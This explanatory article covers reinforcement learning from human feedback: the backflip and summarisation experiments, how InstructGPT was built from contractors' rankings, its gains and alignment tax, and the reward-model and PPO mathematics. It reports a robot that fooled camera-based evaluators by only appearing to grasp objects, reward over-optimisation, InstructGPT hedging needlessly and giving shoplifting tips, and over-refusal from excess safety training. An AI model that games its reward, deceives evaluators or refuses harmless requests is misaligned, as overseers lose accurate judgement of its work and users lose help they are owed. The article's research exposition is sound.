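# Human feedback in AI training: InstructGPT, Dynabench and the limits of human guidance

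## What does it mean to put people inside a training loop?

In artificial intelligence, human feedback is information that people give about a model's behaviour and that developers use to change that behaviour. It shaped much of the way chat assistants respond, including their tendency to answer the questions they are given. The people who supply it are called labelers, raters or crowdworkers, and the term "annotator" covers anyone who writes, ranks, grades or checks data for a model. Some annotators write answers for a model to imitate. Others choose between two answers the model has produced, draw up criteria for grading answers, or look for questions the model gets wrong.

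### Three ways of changing a model

A large language model starts with pretraining. Developers run an enormous body of text through it, and at each point the model gives a probability to every word or word-fragment that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The model picks up a great deal of knowledge this way, because knowledge helps with prediction, but it doesn't pick up the habit of answering questions. If given "How much paracetamol (acetaminophen) can I take for a headache?", a freshly pretrained model might continue with a pharmacist's reply or with three more questions about headaches, since web pages contain both. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes predicting the next word of a web page as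 a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely. The paper introduced InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned from people's rankings of its answers.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same arithmetic to a smaller, chosen set of prompts, each paired with a demonstration, which is an answer a person wrote for the model to imitate. This gets a model to answer, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list three limits. Good demonstrations are expensive, a fixed set of them does not adapt when people's wishes change, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct version to copy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out a problem with the arithmetic itself, which is that it does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones,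 such as a different choice of synonym. If the demonstration reads "four hours", training treats both "two hours" and "4 hrs" simply as departures from the text.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Nobody has to write the right answer, provided that something can compute the reward. In a video game, for example, the reward can be the score.

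There is no score for "a helpful answer", and attempts to write one as a formula quickly go wrong. A formula could count how many words an answer shares with a good reference answer, and summarisation researchers long relied on a measure of this sort called ROUGE. But "take no more than eight tablets a day" and "take more than eight tablets a day" differ by only one word, so a word count would barely separate two opposite instructions. When Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with people's choices between two summaries, the two agreed about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had learned by imitation. On summaries from a better model, they agreed about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Adding terms for length or reading level would not solve the problem, because each is also a stand-in for quality, and reinforcement learning pushes up whatever the formula counts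 whether or not the answers improve. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have specified beforehand, and the training loop relies on this ability.

### The loop

The model produces one or two answers. A person sees them on a screen and responds with whatever the interface offers, such as a button, a scale or a text box. Software stores the response as data, and an algorithm uses the data to update the model. In the next session, the person sees outputs from the updated model.

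In ordinary labelling, someone collects ten thousand photographs, annotators mark the ones with dogs in them, and every model trained on the dataset gets the same photographs, whatever mistakes it makes. In a loop, the model's current behaviour determines what people look at. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) make the statistical point that feedback on observed behaviour covers situations the current policy produces, while feedback on imagined behaviour may not.

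Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the approach practical for large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. They taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips. A person watched two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The interface for one of the games in the same project, shown in *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), had four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, and can't tell. A second network, called a reward model, learned from these choices to predict, as a single number, how well a person would like a given stretch of behaviour. The reward model keeps the human work manageable because the person judges only a few hundred pairs. It scores everything else, and the policy trains on those scores.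 This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The researchers made the 900 comparisons for the backflip themselves in less than an hour, while the robot got through about 70 hours of simulated practice, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). They also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand. It rewarded backward rotation, with bonuses for height, joint movement and backward travel. The robot trained with this formula also did a backflip, but much less elegantly.

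To choose which clips to show a person, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and had each model predict the person's choice. They then showed the person the pairs on which the three predictions differed most. The researchers called this method crude, and in their tests it led to worse performance on some tasks than picking pairs at random.

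On eight standard robotics tasks with a known reward to check against, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The method never got past the first level of Qbert. In the driving game Enduro, it beat the same kind of training on the game's own score, because a learner that explores at random rarely overtakes a car, and annotators gave credit for any progress towards overtaking one.

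Christiano and colleagues also tested gathering all the comparisons at the start of training, with no further feedback as the policy changed. For this test, a program that knew the game's score stood in for the person. In Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same volley indefinitely. Leike and colleagues explain that this happens because the policy keeps exploring and reaches situations on which nobody has given feedback, where the reward model can overestimate the reward. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

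### From clips to text

Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to summaries. They used posts from the discussion site Reddit, about two thirds of them on relationships, each with a short summary by its author. A model first learned to imitate those summaries. Annotators then compared pairs of summaries of the same post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. Before reading the post, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which revealed ambiguities they might have missed if they had already known the story. The team released a dataset of 64,832 of these comparisons.

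This loop was slow because annotators worked through large batches between rounds of retraining. An earlier project had produced summaries that its annotators rated highly but its researchers did not. Stiennon and colleagues therefore stayed in close contact with the people they hired, through a shared chat room, office hours and regular comments on their work. On one subset of the comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so there was little room for annotators to agree with them more often.

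Annotators preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback over those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate the Reddit summaries, the figure was 43%. Length explains part of the gain, since the feedback models wrote longer summaries, and controlling for it lowers their rate by about five percentage points. It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the use of comparisons, because the imitation model learned from whatever Reddit users wrote, while the feedback model was trained using thousands of hours of paid, closely supervised judgement. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford an equal amount of careful demonstrations, so the experiment did not compare the two kinds of human effort at equal cost.

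The reward model favoured long summaries more than people did. When the team optimised a policy too hard against an early version of it, annotators liked the summaries less and less, until higher predicted scores corresponded to worse summaries. A KL penalty limited this by lowering the reward as the policy drifted from the model's starting behaviour.

### What a person can supply

Comparisons are only one thing a person can put into the loop. Suppose a model gives two answers to the paracetamol question. Answer A is short and friendly, and recommends two 500 mg tablets every two hours until the headache goes. Answer B is stiff and four paragraphs long, but it correctly gives the usual adult limit of one or two tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight in 24 hours.

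An annotator can ignore both answers and write a demonstration, in this case two clear sentences with the correct limit. This gives the model one complete example of a good answer, but doesn't show which parts mattered or how bad answer A was.

A person can make a comparison with one click. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because they found that people compared more consistently than they scored. A comparison records that B beat A, but not by how much or why, and B may still be a poor answer. Liu and colleagues show mathematically that adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine what counts as good enough.

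To make a correction, the annotator edits answer A, changing "two hours" to "four hours" and adding the daily limit. The edit shows where the answer was wrong and how to fix it, and it keeps the friendly tone, which was already fine. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on small edits of this kind to summaries. The larger model scored the improved summary higher 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as a separate group of people chose it (84.1%).

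The annotator can also write a rubric, which is a list of weighted grading criteria. It might give five points for stating the 24-hour limit, three for warning that cold remedies can also contain paracetamol, and one for staying under a hundred words. Metz and colleagues would call this descriptive feedback. It concerns features of answers, so it applies even to answers that do not exist yet. A person or another model still has to grade each answer against the rubric.

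The annotator can also change the question instead of the answers. For example, they might ask, "I've had two cold-and-flu sachets this morning. How many paracetamol can I take?" Many such sachets contain paracetamol, so a model that again allows eight tablets has failed, and a pharmacist could confirm it. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform where people write examples that a live model gets wrong and other people check them. It was used at first for simpler tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. These examples show developers where the model is weak, but developers also need the right answers to train on them.

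### Preference and expertise

Suppose one annotator chooses answer B because she knows the correct dosage, while another chooses answer A because it is short and kind, without noticing that its advice is dangerous. The database records both choices in the same form, although the first reflects expertise (what a person knows to be correct) and the second reflects preference (what a person wants).

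*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that annotators can play. They can extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, give evidence about some fact, or hold authority as a representative sample of the public, with a say that counts because of who they are. Coyne argues that developers rarely make clear which role they are asking annotators to play. Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral has no correct answer, and Coyne would largely leave it to the designers. Whether it gives the right medication dose is a matter of fact. Offensiveness falls in between, because the fact to establish is what a community thinks.

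For the dose, a developer should look for people with the relevant knowledge, can treat disagreement as a sign that somebody is mistaken, and can reasonably go with the majority. For offensiveness, however, the spread of opinion is what the developer needs to measure, and dropping annotators for disagreeing removes that information. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT followed the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers.

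Coyne proposes having different people judge accuracy and tone, with separate instructions for each. This costs more, and Coyne concedes that someone must still decide how much weight to give each judgement. A correct answer that nobody finishes reading may do less good than a readable one with a small error, and neither the pharmacist nor the average user is obviously the right person to choose between them.

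People can misjudge what a system is doing because they lack information, even when they all want the same thing. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp objects while people evaluated it on video. The evaluators had little sense of depth from the video, and the robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge the distance.

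## How was InstructGPT built from people's judgements, and what did it gain?

In 2021, OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. As a result, when researchers gave it a definition of "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using the word, it produced three more definitions, each followed by the same request. A contractor working for OpenAI answered the same prompt with a sentence about running into Margaret and meeting Tom. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further on roughly 13,000 demonstrations like the contractor's, and then on people's rankings of model answers to about 33,000 prompts.

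### Forty contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 annotators through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies people to label data. Earlier projects had mostly needed people who could judge a summary, but these annotators would see whatever customers typed, some of it sexual, violent or political. Ouyang and colleagues therefore designed a screening test largely around such material.

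Candidates flagged sensitive passages in prompts and answers that the researchers had already labelled. They also ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own. The cut-off for each task was 75% agreement with the researchers. Candidates then wrote replies to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers marked the replies out of seven, with a cut-off of six. They also said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for. OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it used this question to look for a team that would, between them, notice many kinds of offence. The cut-offs were soft, and the researchers made the final choice by judgement.

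So two of the four parts measured how much a candidate agreed with OpenAI's staff. That is a sensible way to find careful people, but it also finds people who share the staff's taste, and a score of 75% doesn't show which kind of person a candidate is.

### Getting the first prompts

OpenAI wanted to train on the instructions people give to a model, but hardly anyone gave GPT-3 instructions, because it didn't reliably follow them. Someone who wanted baby names would instead type the start of a numbered list, with Alfred and Theo filled in, and let the model continue it.

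The annotators therefore wrote the first prompts themselves. For "plain" prompts, they wrote any task they could think of, as long as the tasks varied. They also wrote "few-shot" prompts, which combine an instruction with several worked examples, such as a request to classify tweets followed by tweets already marked positive or negative. For a third kind, they worked from uses people had described when applying to join the waiting list for OpenAI's service. To protect the applicants, a separate annotator first turned the applications into vague task descriptions, leaving out anything specific to one applicant.

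OpenAI used this material to train a first model by supervised fine-tuning, and in January 2021 put it on the Playground, a web page where customers could try models by hand. Because this model took instructions, customers wrote them, and OpenAI collected what they wrote. Each time customers switched to an InstructGPT model, they saw an alert that their prompts could be used to train later versions. OpenAI left out prompts from customers' own products because consent was easier to get on the Playground. The team also removed personal details, dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and took no more than about 200 from any one customer. No customer's prompts appeared in both the training set and the test set.

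This process produced three datasets. The first contains 12,725 training prompts with demonstrations. Annotators wrote the demonstrations and 11,295 of the prompts. This took less work than the totals suggest, because the team made several training items from one few-shot prompt with several worked examples, varying which examples the model saw and which it had to answer. Most demonstrations were also short, with a median length of 18 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for annotators' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.

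The second dataset, used to train the reward model, has rankings for 33,207 prompts, four fifths of them from customers. The third has 31,144 prompts, all from customers, and no human judgements. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model produced about 256,000 answers to these prompts, roughly eight for each, and the reward model scored them.

InstructGPT learned to imitate example answers mostly on tasks that contractors made up, and it learned from rankings mostly on tasks that customers submitted. Over 96% of the prompts were in English. Of the customers' prompts, 45.6% asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement, and another 11.2% asked for ideas.

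### What an annotator saw

Annotators saw one model answer at a time, alongside its prompt. They scored its overall quality from 1 to 7, then answered yes/no questions about whether it failed to follow the instruction, would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, contained sexual or violent content, gave harmful advice, denigrated a protected group, or expressed a moral judgement. Earlier in the project, annotators had simply marked whether an answer was potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

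After scoring the answers to a prompt one at a time, the annotator saw them all together and ranked them from best to worst. Each prompt had four to nine answers, and the researchers encouraged ties when two seemed about equally good. Ranking produces many comparisons per prompt, because four answers contain six pairs and nine contain 36. The 33,207 prompts therefore yielded at least 199,000 pairs, and possibly several times that, before the team discarded ties. The pairs from one prompt are far from independent, though, because the same person ranked all the answers together.

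Annotators skipped prompts when they could not tell what the writer wanted. OpenAI also generally told them to skip evaluations that needed expertise they lacked, although some used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they didn't speak.

The written instructions changed during the project. For the final evaluations, annotators looked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and the instructions gave examples of each. A helpful answer should not assume that "football" means the American game. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer should reject the premise rather than say the matter is unclear. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness. The exception was when one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law.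 Under this rule, a stiff but correct answer about paracetamol ranks above a friendly but dangerous one. In borderline cases, annotators had to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

Annotators put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced the training data. When a user asks for something harmful, however, the most helpful answer may be the worst one. Training a model to refuse would have meant deciding what it should refuse and for whom, and Ouyang and colleagues left this for later work. For the evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first because these were what they "really care about".

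### How often they agreed

All 19 annotators who answered an anonymous survey said the instructions made clear what to do, but the annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons. The agreement rate between annotators suggests that a different annotator would have given a different verdict on roughly one comparison in four, but the data don't show which ones. Some of these disagreements will be mistakes and others will be real differences about what a good answer is, and a single judgement isn't enough to tell them apart.

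Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of annotators from the same vendors. This group took no screening test and produced no training data, yet its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the screened group. It isn't clear why, but the result suggests that the screened group's agreement didn't come only from hiring people who thought like the researchers.

The reward model predicted an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator would have. In one experiment, the researchers divided the annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Its accuracy was 72.4% for people whose judgements were used in training and 69.6% for those left out. Within this pool of contractors, the model had learned something more general than the habits of particular people, but the experiment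 does not show whether the same holds outside the pool.

### What the judgements bought

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three. Most of the rankings were of answers from models that had learned only from demonstrations, so the feedback process was less iterative than it might have been.

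In the main test, annotators compared each model's answers with those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations, which the researchers chose because its performance was near the middle of the group. The prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to training. By this measure, the smallest InstructGPT did better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size. When annotators compared the largest InstructGPT with GPT-3 directly, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, plus or minus three points.

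Plain GPT-3 is a weak baseline, because users could already improve its output by putting some examples of good behaviour before a request. Two of the researchers competed to write the best set of examples. Each spent an hour on it, and the winning entry was the one that got GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. The rate at which people preferred InstructGPT's output fell to 71% when GPT-3 had this help, which is probably the fairer comparison.

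The test prompts also favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for an earlier version of it. The researchers repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got much the same result, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse on these. Annotators who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

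The largest InstructGPT beat the common opponent, which had been fine-tuned only on demonstrations, 73% of the time. This is the closest available measure of what the rankings added, but some of the gain may have come from the tens of thousands of customers' prompts used in the later stages, which the opponent had never trained on.

Some evidence suggests that the prompts mattered a good deal. Ouyang and colleagues trained two more copies of GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Both copies did slightly worse than the model trained on 13,000 demonstrations, and annotators preferred InstructGPT to either copy nearly four times out of five. Academic datasets lean towards tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and answering questions, but those made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

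Some of the gains were in accuracy. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from a text in the prompt, GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest version did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

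How toxic InstructGPT was depended on its instructions. The researchers had the models continue the openings of sentences, many of them already unpleasant. When the prompt included a request to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. Without that request, the difference disappeared. When the researchers asked for maximally biased and offensive language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, with an average score from an automatic toxicity detector of 0.40 against 0.29 for the largest models. One would expect this from training that put helpfulness first, because it made the model better at following instructions, including instructions to be offensive.

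InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on tests of bias. The tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether the mechanic who finished the repair is "he" or "she", and measure how evenly the model divides its probability between them. A score of 1 means no preference, and lower scores count as more biased. On one set of pairs, the largest GPT-3 and the largest InstructGPT both scored 0.41. When the prompt included a request to be respectful, GPT-3 fell to 0.36 and InstructGPT to 0.24. Ouyang and colleagues thought that the trained models had become more certain of their choices, whether or not those choices were stereotypes, so the test may partly measure confidence.

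### The alignment tax

Training on human feedback also made the model worse at some things. The researchers called this an "alignment tax", meaning performance lost by making a model do what people want. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four public tests, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | With reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning and pretraining text |
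|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing a plausible next sentence (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column is the version that OpenAI called InstructGPT. Alongside each batch of reinforcement learning, the team also trained this model to predict the kind of text GPT-3 had originally learned from, using eight such examples for every answer the model wrote. This doubled the training time and hardly changed how much annotators liked the answers. It recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation, and raised the HellaSwag score above its starting point. The simpler remedy of a much larger KL penalty did not restore the scores, even at a hundred times the usual strength,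 at least on the smallest model.

DROP looks like an exception, because most of the fall in score had already happened after training on the demonstrations, and adding pretraining text barely helped. With four worked examples in the prompt, though, InstructGPT scored 33.3, only two points below GPT-3's 35.3. The scoring counts the words an answer shares with a short expected answer, such as "25 to 44", so some of the gap in the table may reflect InstructGPT's phrasing more than its ability to work out the answers.

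The alignment tax matters because people are less likely to adopt a better-behaved model if it is also less capable, as OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) points out. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) treats the tax as something developers can manage by adjusting the strength of the reward and the mix of data, and warns that too much safety training makes models refuse harmless requests. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to choose training comparisons so that the model gains as much and forgets as little as possible.

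Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took far less computing than pretraining GPT-3. For the largest model, training on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations per second. OpenAI argued that so little training could not have taught the model much that was new, and that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out.

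The model's behaviour in other languages fits this account. When the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more ideas for stories. InstructGPT wrote the story in French, although almost none of its feedback was in French. The same request in Swedish produced a story mostly in English. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the point and did not measure how often the model succeeded.

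In January 2022, OpenAI made updated versions of InstructGPT, trained on the same human data, the default models in its service. Preference tuning was the last and central stage of that recipe, but from 2025, according to Lambert and Timbers (2026) in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning became the central stage. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a Chinese model trained first with reinforcement learning on reasoning and on multi-step tasks with tools, and then on qualities such as empathy and writing style. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers used no human preferences in reinforcement learning, because a program could check the answer to every prompt.

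### How an instruction left its mark

Some of InstructGPT's faults seem to reflect what its annotators preferred. When the researchers asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 listed more questions, including one about getting away with murder, while InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical suggestions. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to their instruction that annotators put helpfulness first when judging training data.

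InstructGPT could also fail to reject false assumptions in questions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it responded that there were many theories and listed several. The researchers suspected that this happened because few of the training prompts contained false assumptions, so the model had little training in rejecting them.

Their other example is a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3's answer was that the cannonball would bounce off because pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT's answer began with the claim that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. It then covered the size and density of the cannonball, the material of the pumpkin and the distance between them, and mentioned only at the very end that the pumpkin might be obliterated.

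Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told annotators to reward epistemic humility, or openness about what one doesn't know. Annotators who follow this instruction will often rank a cautious answer above a confident one, and often rightly. But if cautious answers win often enough, the reward model can learn to reward cautious phrasing itself, and the policy can then score higher by hedging on any question, even one with a clear answer.

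This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it in the original work. A test would need two sets of rankings of the same answers, made under instructions that differed only on this point, and a model trained on each set. The researchers said more study was needed on how different instructions and interfaces affect the finished model.

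## How does a ranking change a model's behaviour?

A ranking changes a model in two stages. Its comparisons train a reward model, whose scores then train the policy. InstructGPT was trained this way, and its formulas show how an annotator's choice affects the model, including in some ways the annotator did not intend.

### From choices to scores

A reward model reads a prompt x and an answer y and produces one number, r(x, y). Annotators never supply this number, because they only choose between answers. To get from choices to numbers, researchers assume that the difference between two rewards determines how likely each choice is. The usual version is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two answers A and B to the same prompt:

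P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P stands for probability, r(A) is short for r(x, A), and e is a constant, about 2.718. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. If A has a reward of 1.2 and B has 0.2, the difference is 1, and the probability of preferring A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 0.731. A difference of 3 raises the probability to 0.953.

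This assumption puts all answers to a prompt on a single scale and treats choices that go against the order as noise. No set of rewards can represent annotators who mostly prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Training adjusts the reward model to assign higher probability to the choices people made. The loss on a comparison, which training reduces, is −log P(the choice the person made), where log is the natural logarithm. With rewards of 1.2 for A and 0.2 for B, the loss is 0.313 if the person chose A and 1.313 if they chose B. A model that gave both responses the same reward would assign each choice a probability of 0.5 and have a loss of 0.693 either way.

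Each comparison changes the gap between the two scores in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the answer chosen. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model assigns A a probability of 73.1%, so choosing A widens the gap in proportion to 0.269 and choosing B narrows it in proportion to 0.731. If many people compare the same two answers and 73.1% choose A, these changes balance when the gap is exactly 1.

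The gap between two answers' reward scores reflects how consistently annotators prefer one to the other, not how much better it is. If a third of annotators miss a dangerous dose of paracetamol but nearly all of them notice a clumsy opening sentence, the reward model will learn a bigger gap for the clumsy sentence than for the dose.

Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, fitting the weights is a familiar statistical method, logistic regression, applied to the differences between the two answers' features. In InstructGPT, the features came from a language model. The researchers replaced its final layer, which gives probabilities to the next token, with one that outputs a single number. Since only differences between rewards matter, they then shifted all the rewards so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged zero.

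### Keeping a prompt's comparisons together

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. Each answer pairs with K − 1 others, and dividing by 2 avoids counting each pair twice. Four answers therefore give 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 comparisons, and nine give 9 × 8 / 2 = 36.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it fitted the training comparisons at the expense of new ones. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass through the shuffled data trains the model on the same text eight times. The researchers therefore put all the comparisons from one prompt into the same batch, the group of examples behind a single update. For one prompt, the loss is

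loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum over pairs of log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

where w is the answer the annotator preferred in a pair and l is the other one. Dividing by the number of pairs gives a prompt with 36 comparisons the same weight as a prompt with six. The overfitting stopped, and the model predicted unseen choices much better. Training also became cheaper, because the model could read each of the nine answers once and reuse the nine scores in all 36 comparisons. A batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons.

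### The reinforcement learning objective

In the second stage, the reward model stays fixed and the policy changes. For InstructGPT, training tried to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of [ log π(t) ]

The first average runs over customers' prompts x and the answers y that the policy writes to them. π(y|x) is the probability the policy assigns to answer y after prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability assigned by the model the policy started from, which had learned only from demonstrations. The second average runs over passages t of the kind used in pretraining, and π(t) is the probability the policy assigns to a passage. β sets the strength of the KL penalty and γ sets the strength of the pretraining term. InstructGPT used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8.

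Suppose training has made the policy 1.5 times as likely as the starting model to pick each token in a 40-token answer. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so the logarithms for the 40 tokens add up to 16.2. The penalty is 0.02 × 16.2 = 0.32, which reduces a reward of 1.2 to 0.88. This penalty is modest, given that the policy is now about 11 million times as likely to write that exact answer.

If training has made an answer less likely, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. But the logarithm's average over the policy's own answers can't be negative. This average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the starting model, and it gives the penalty its name.

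The penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so a model could get worse at a rarely requested task such as translation without increasing the penalty much. This probably explains why a far larger β failed to restore InstructGPT's lost scores on public tests, while adding pretraining text recovered many of them. On the smallest model, a γ of 20 or more reversed the losses on the two tests used for tuning. Raising γ also lowered the reward somewhat, and the researchers chose 27.8 because it worked at all three model sizes.

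### What PPO does

The policy picks each token at random from a fixed list, with odds set by its parameters. A small change to the parameters alters those odds but not the text already written, so an algorithm can't simply trace the score back through the text to the parameters. So OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which works by trial and error.

The policy generates 512 answers, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates at each token the reward the full answer will get. The advantage is the actual reward minus this estimate. PPO makes the tokens in an answer more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. An answer with a reward of 1.2 therefore becomes less likely if the value function estimated 1.5.

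An estimate from a few hundred answers is noisy, so PPO limits how much the policy learns from one batch. For each token, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes how clipping this ratio removes the incentive to move it outside a narrow range, which was 0.8 to 1.2 in InstructGPT. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, there was no incentive to raise its probability above 0.12.

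Many small updates can still add up to a large change in the policy, and InstructGPT's training took about 500 batches. Clipping limits how far each update moves the policy from its previous version, while the KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves further from the starting model.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Stiennon and colleagues' summaries got worse when they optimised the policy too strongly against an early reward model. In this failure, called reward over-optimisation, the learned reward rises while true quality falls. It can happen when the longer answers that annotators ranked were usually better, and the reward model learned to score length highly. The policy eventually writes longer answers than any the annotators saw, and the extra paragraphs raise the score without adding anything useful.

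Measuring overoptimisation takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

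They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n, where the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, and simple curves fitted it well:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a reflects how fast the policy improves at first, and b reflects how fast over-optimisation reduces the gain. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the gain is zero.

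The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and its predictions held for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b and reached higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times didn't.

The KL penalty raised the small model's score at a given distance but not the gold score, so its effect resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. In real projects, people also sometimes choose an answer that only looks good. Their design leaves out this source of error because the gold model's labels were correct by definition.

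A reward model's errors do not always cause this decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a reward model scores every answer too high by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so picking the highest-scoring of n answers does no harm. The damage comes from errors that favour particular kinds of answer.

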